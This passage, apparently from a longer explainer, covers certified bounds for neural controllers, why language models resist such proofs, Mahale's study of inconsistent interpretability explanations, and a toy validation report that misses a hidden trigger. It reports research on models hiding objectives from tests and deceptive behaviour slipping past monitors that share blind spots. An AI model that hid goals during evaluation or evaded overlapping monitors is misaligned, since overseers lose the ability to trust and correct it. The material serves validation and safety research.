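The calculation uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. L was derived from the weights, layer by layer. The region was then divided into small cells, and the polynomial was compared with the network at the centre of each.

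Suppose there is one input between 0 and 1, the slope limit L is 2, and there are 1,000 equal cells. Every point is within 0.0005 of a centre, so the network and the polynomial can each change by at most 0.001 between a point and its nearest centre. If they differ by at most 0.01 at the centres, they differ by at most 0.012 anywhere. The limit also rules out a hidden behaviour in which the output rises by 20 and falls back between two neighbouring centres, because that would need a slope of about 40,000.

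One of their examples is a system with two state variables and a controller that has 20 neurons in each hidden layer. A polynomial of degree three in each variable matched the controller to within about 0.015. They used the polynomial to calculate a set containing every state the system could reach from a small starting region, and proved that the system would be inside its target after 35 steps. This took about ten minutes. A simpler method, which tracked only the range of the controller's output, gave limits that grew too wide to be useful. The weakness of the polynomial method is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 1,000 cells per input, two inputs need a million cells and four need a trillion.

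The form of the polynomial can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near one point, with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a whole interval. For the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gave a certified range about 30 million times too wide, while the Chebyshev range was 1.3 times as wide as the true one.

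The program returns either "PROVEN" or "UNKNOWN". For one oscillating system, 50,000 simulations from a wide set of starting points were all safe, but simulations cannot prove that every path is safe. The Taylor version lost its guarantee at step 17 of 100 and returned "UNKNOWN", while the Chebyshev version proved safety for the same system. An "UNKNOWN" can therefore result from a loose calculation even when the system is safe. A compact proof that guarantees only 0% accuracy can be loose in the same way.

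Newer tools handle larger systems. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) used simple polynomials with certified error bounds to plan robot and drone movements in systems with up to 72 dimensions. They also trained networks to be easier to certify by penalising large sets of reachable states.

### Why language models are out of reach

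Nobody has produced such a guarantee for the full behaviour of a large language model. One reason is the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try a number of inputs proportional to the total. A proof about all inputs is practical only if the inputs have a structure that lets one step of the proof cover many of them.

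Text also lacks the small input changes that make certification possible for controllers. A robot's position can change by a millimetre, but no equally small change turns "reward" into "penalty". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) adds that approximation errors accumulate across attention layers until the certified limits are too loose to be informative. If each of 40 layers could double an error of 0.001, the worst case would exceed a billion, even if the real error stayed small. The study did prove exact results for classifiers that screen language models for harmful content, but the proof covers only the classifier's final step.

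Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant would help, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that this lowers accuracy and still gives weak guarantees. A proof also needs an exact definition of what it rules out. Engineers can define a safe drone position with a few inequalities, but nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous answer. In theory, a network could also have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find.

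### How the choice of analysis changes the claim

An unproven claim about a mechanism depends on the analysis behind it. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to file documents explaining how their systems work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same network with the same software would file compatible explanations.

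Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, and varied seven choices in the search, including the values that replaced ablated parts, the score, the size threshold and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour and how widely it was spread across the network.

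Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale measured disagreement by the chance that two of them, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late layers, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

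| What Mahale compared | Chance that two analyses disagree |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Analyses with the same evaluation score | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is spread widely and sits mainly in early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it involves few components and sits mainly in late layers. A regulator could not accept both. Mahale proposes that a provider should file an explanation only if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it. At the loosest tolerance in the study, the required share is 80%, and none of the six types of statement reached it.

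The 73.2% figure partly reflects the design of the study. Circuit size affects the statement and depends mainly on the combination of ablation method and altered prompts, so comparing circuits of the same size removes much of the disagreement. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one of the four scores accounted for 52% of those that did. An expert might also reject some combinations that Mahale counted as equally defensible. Circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones of that size, so they carried some information. But even the 27.1% is high for a statement as coarse as "early", "middle" or "late". The study covers one small network and one task, and the result may differ for larger models.

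A provider can apply the same test to any explanation. It lists the reasonable ways to do the analysis, decides in advance which results would support which claims, runs every version, and reports how many support the claim it wants to make.

### Relying on partial explanations

Researchers broadly agree that a partial explanation cannot show that a network is safe, but they disagree about what should supplement it. Barez and colleagues argue that finding no deception in a surrogate does not rule it out in the network. They also warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

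Ordinary tests have a similar limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests can show that a model has an ability or stays within a limit on bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They think ruling out a hidden objective requires evidence from inside the network, although current methods cannot yet supply enough of it. They want outside evaluators to have enough access to use probes, swap activations and compare a model before and after training.

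Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition described earlier, is less sure that looking inside a network has a special advantage. He once believed interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system could fake its words more easily than its internal processing. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability has equally serious problems of its own. Its tools leave errors, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a network would be enough to rule out deception. So he recommends combining it with other safeguards, such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave.

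The argument for using several layers depends on the layers making different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions, 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same actions.

In an online discussion of Nanda's argument, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part alone and discard the rest. Nanda agreed that this might help if it were feasible, but doubted that people would really understand everything they kept. For example, the exact values of an SAE's features could carry information that their descriptions leave out. If the surrogate replaced the network, researchers would no longer need to validate its fidelity, but they would need to check that it is safe and performs well enough to be useful.

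Google DeepMind has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards more practical uses of interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu call this a retreat, while Nanda's argument supports it. They disagree about where to look for better evidence, but this makes little difference to what a validator can claim today. The validator can report which behaviours they looked for, on which inputs, and how common a behaviour would have to be for the search to find it.

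### A validation report for the toy network

Suppose a validator doesn't know about t and tests the surrogate g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ on 10,000 random inputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the trigger. The report below describes that case. Everything in it is true, even though the validator missed the network's hidden behaviour.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On inputs like those tested, the surrogate predicts the network's output. On the inputs used for interventions, the network calculates 3x₁ and 4x₂ separately and adds them. |
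| Inputs covered | 10,000 new inputs, with x₁ and x₂ drawn independently from standard normal distributions after the validator had fixed the surrogate. |
| Fit | The FVE is 1 and the largest residual is 0. With 95% confidence, the surrogate is wrong on at most 3 in 10,000 inputs from this source. |
| Rivals tried | 7x₁ has an FVE of −0.28. Weighted sums in random directions, scaled to fit, average 0.5. A rival that first calculates x₁ + x₂ fits perfectly, so only an intervention can rule it out. |
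| Interventions | With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, setting the component whose value is 3 to zero changes the output from 11 to 8. The surrogate predicts 8 and the x₁ + x₂ rival predicts 2. Swapping in values from 200 other inputs also gives the results the surrogate predicts. |
| Residual findings | There is no residual to plot or predict. A search that varied x₁ and x₂ to increase it found nothing. |
| Not claimed | The report gives no limit on the error for every input, and no error rate for inputs from another source or inputs chosen by an attacker. It does not claim that the network is safe or has no hidden behaviour. |
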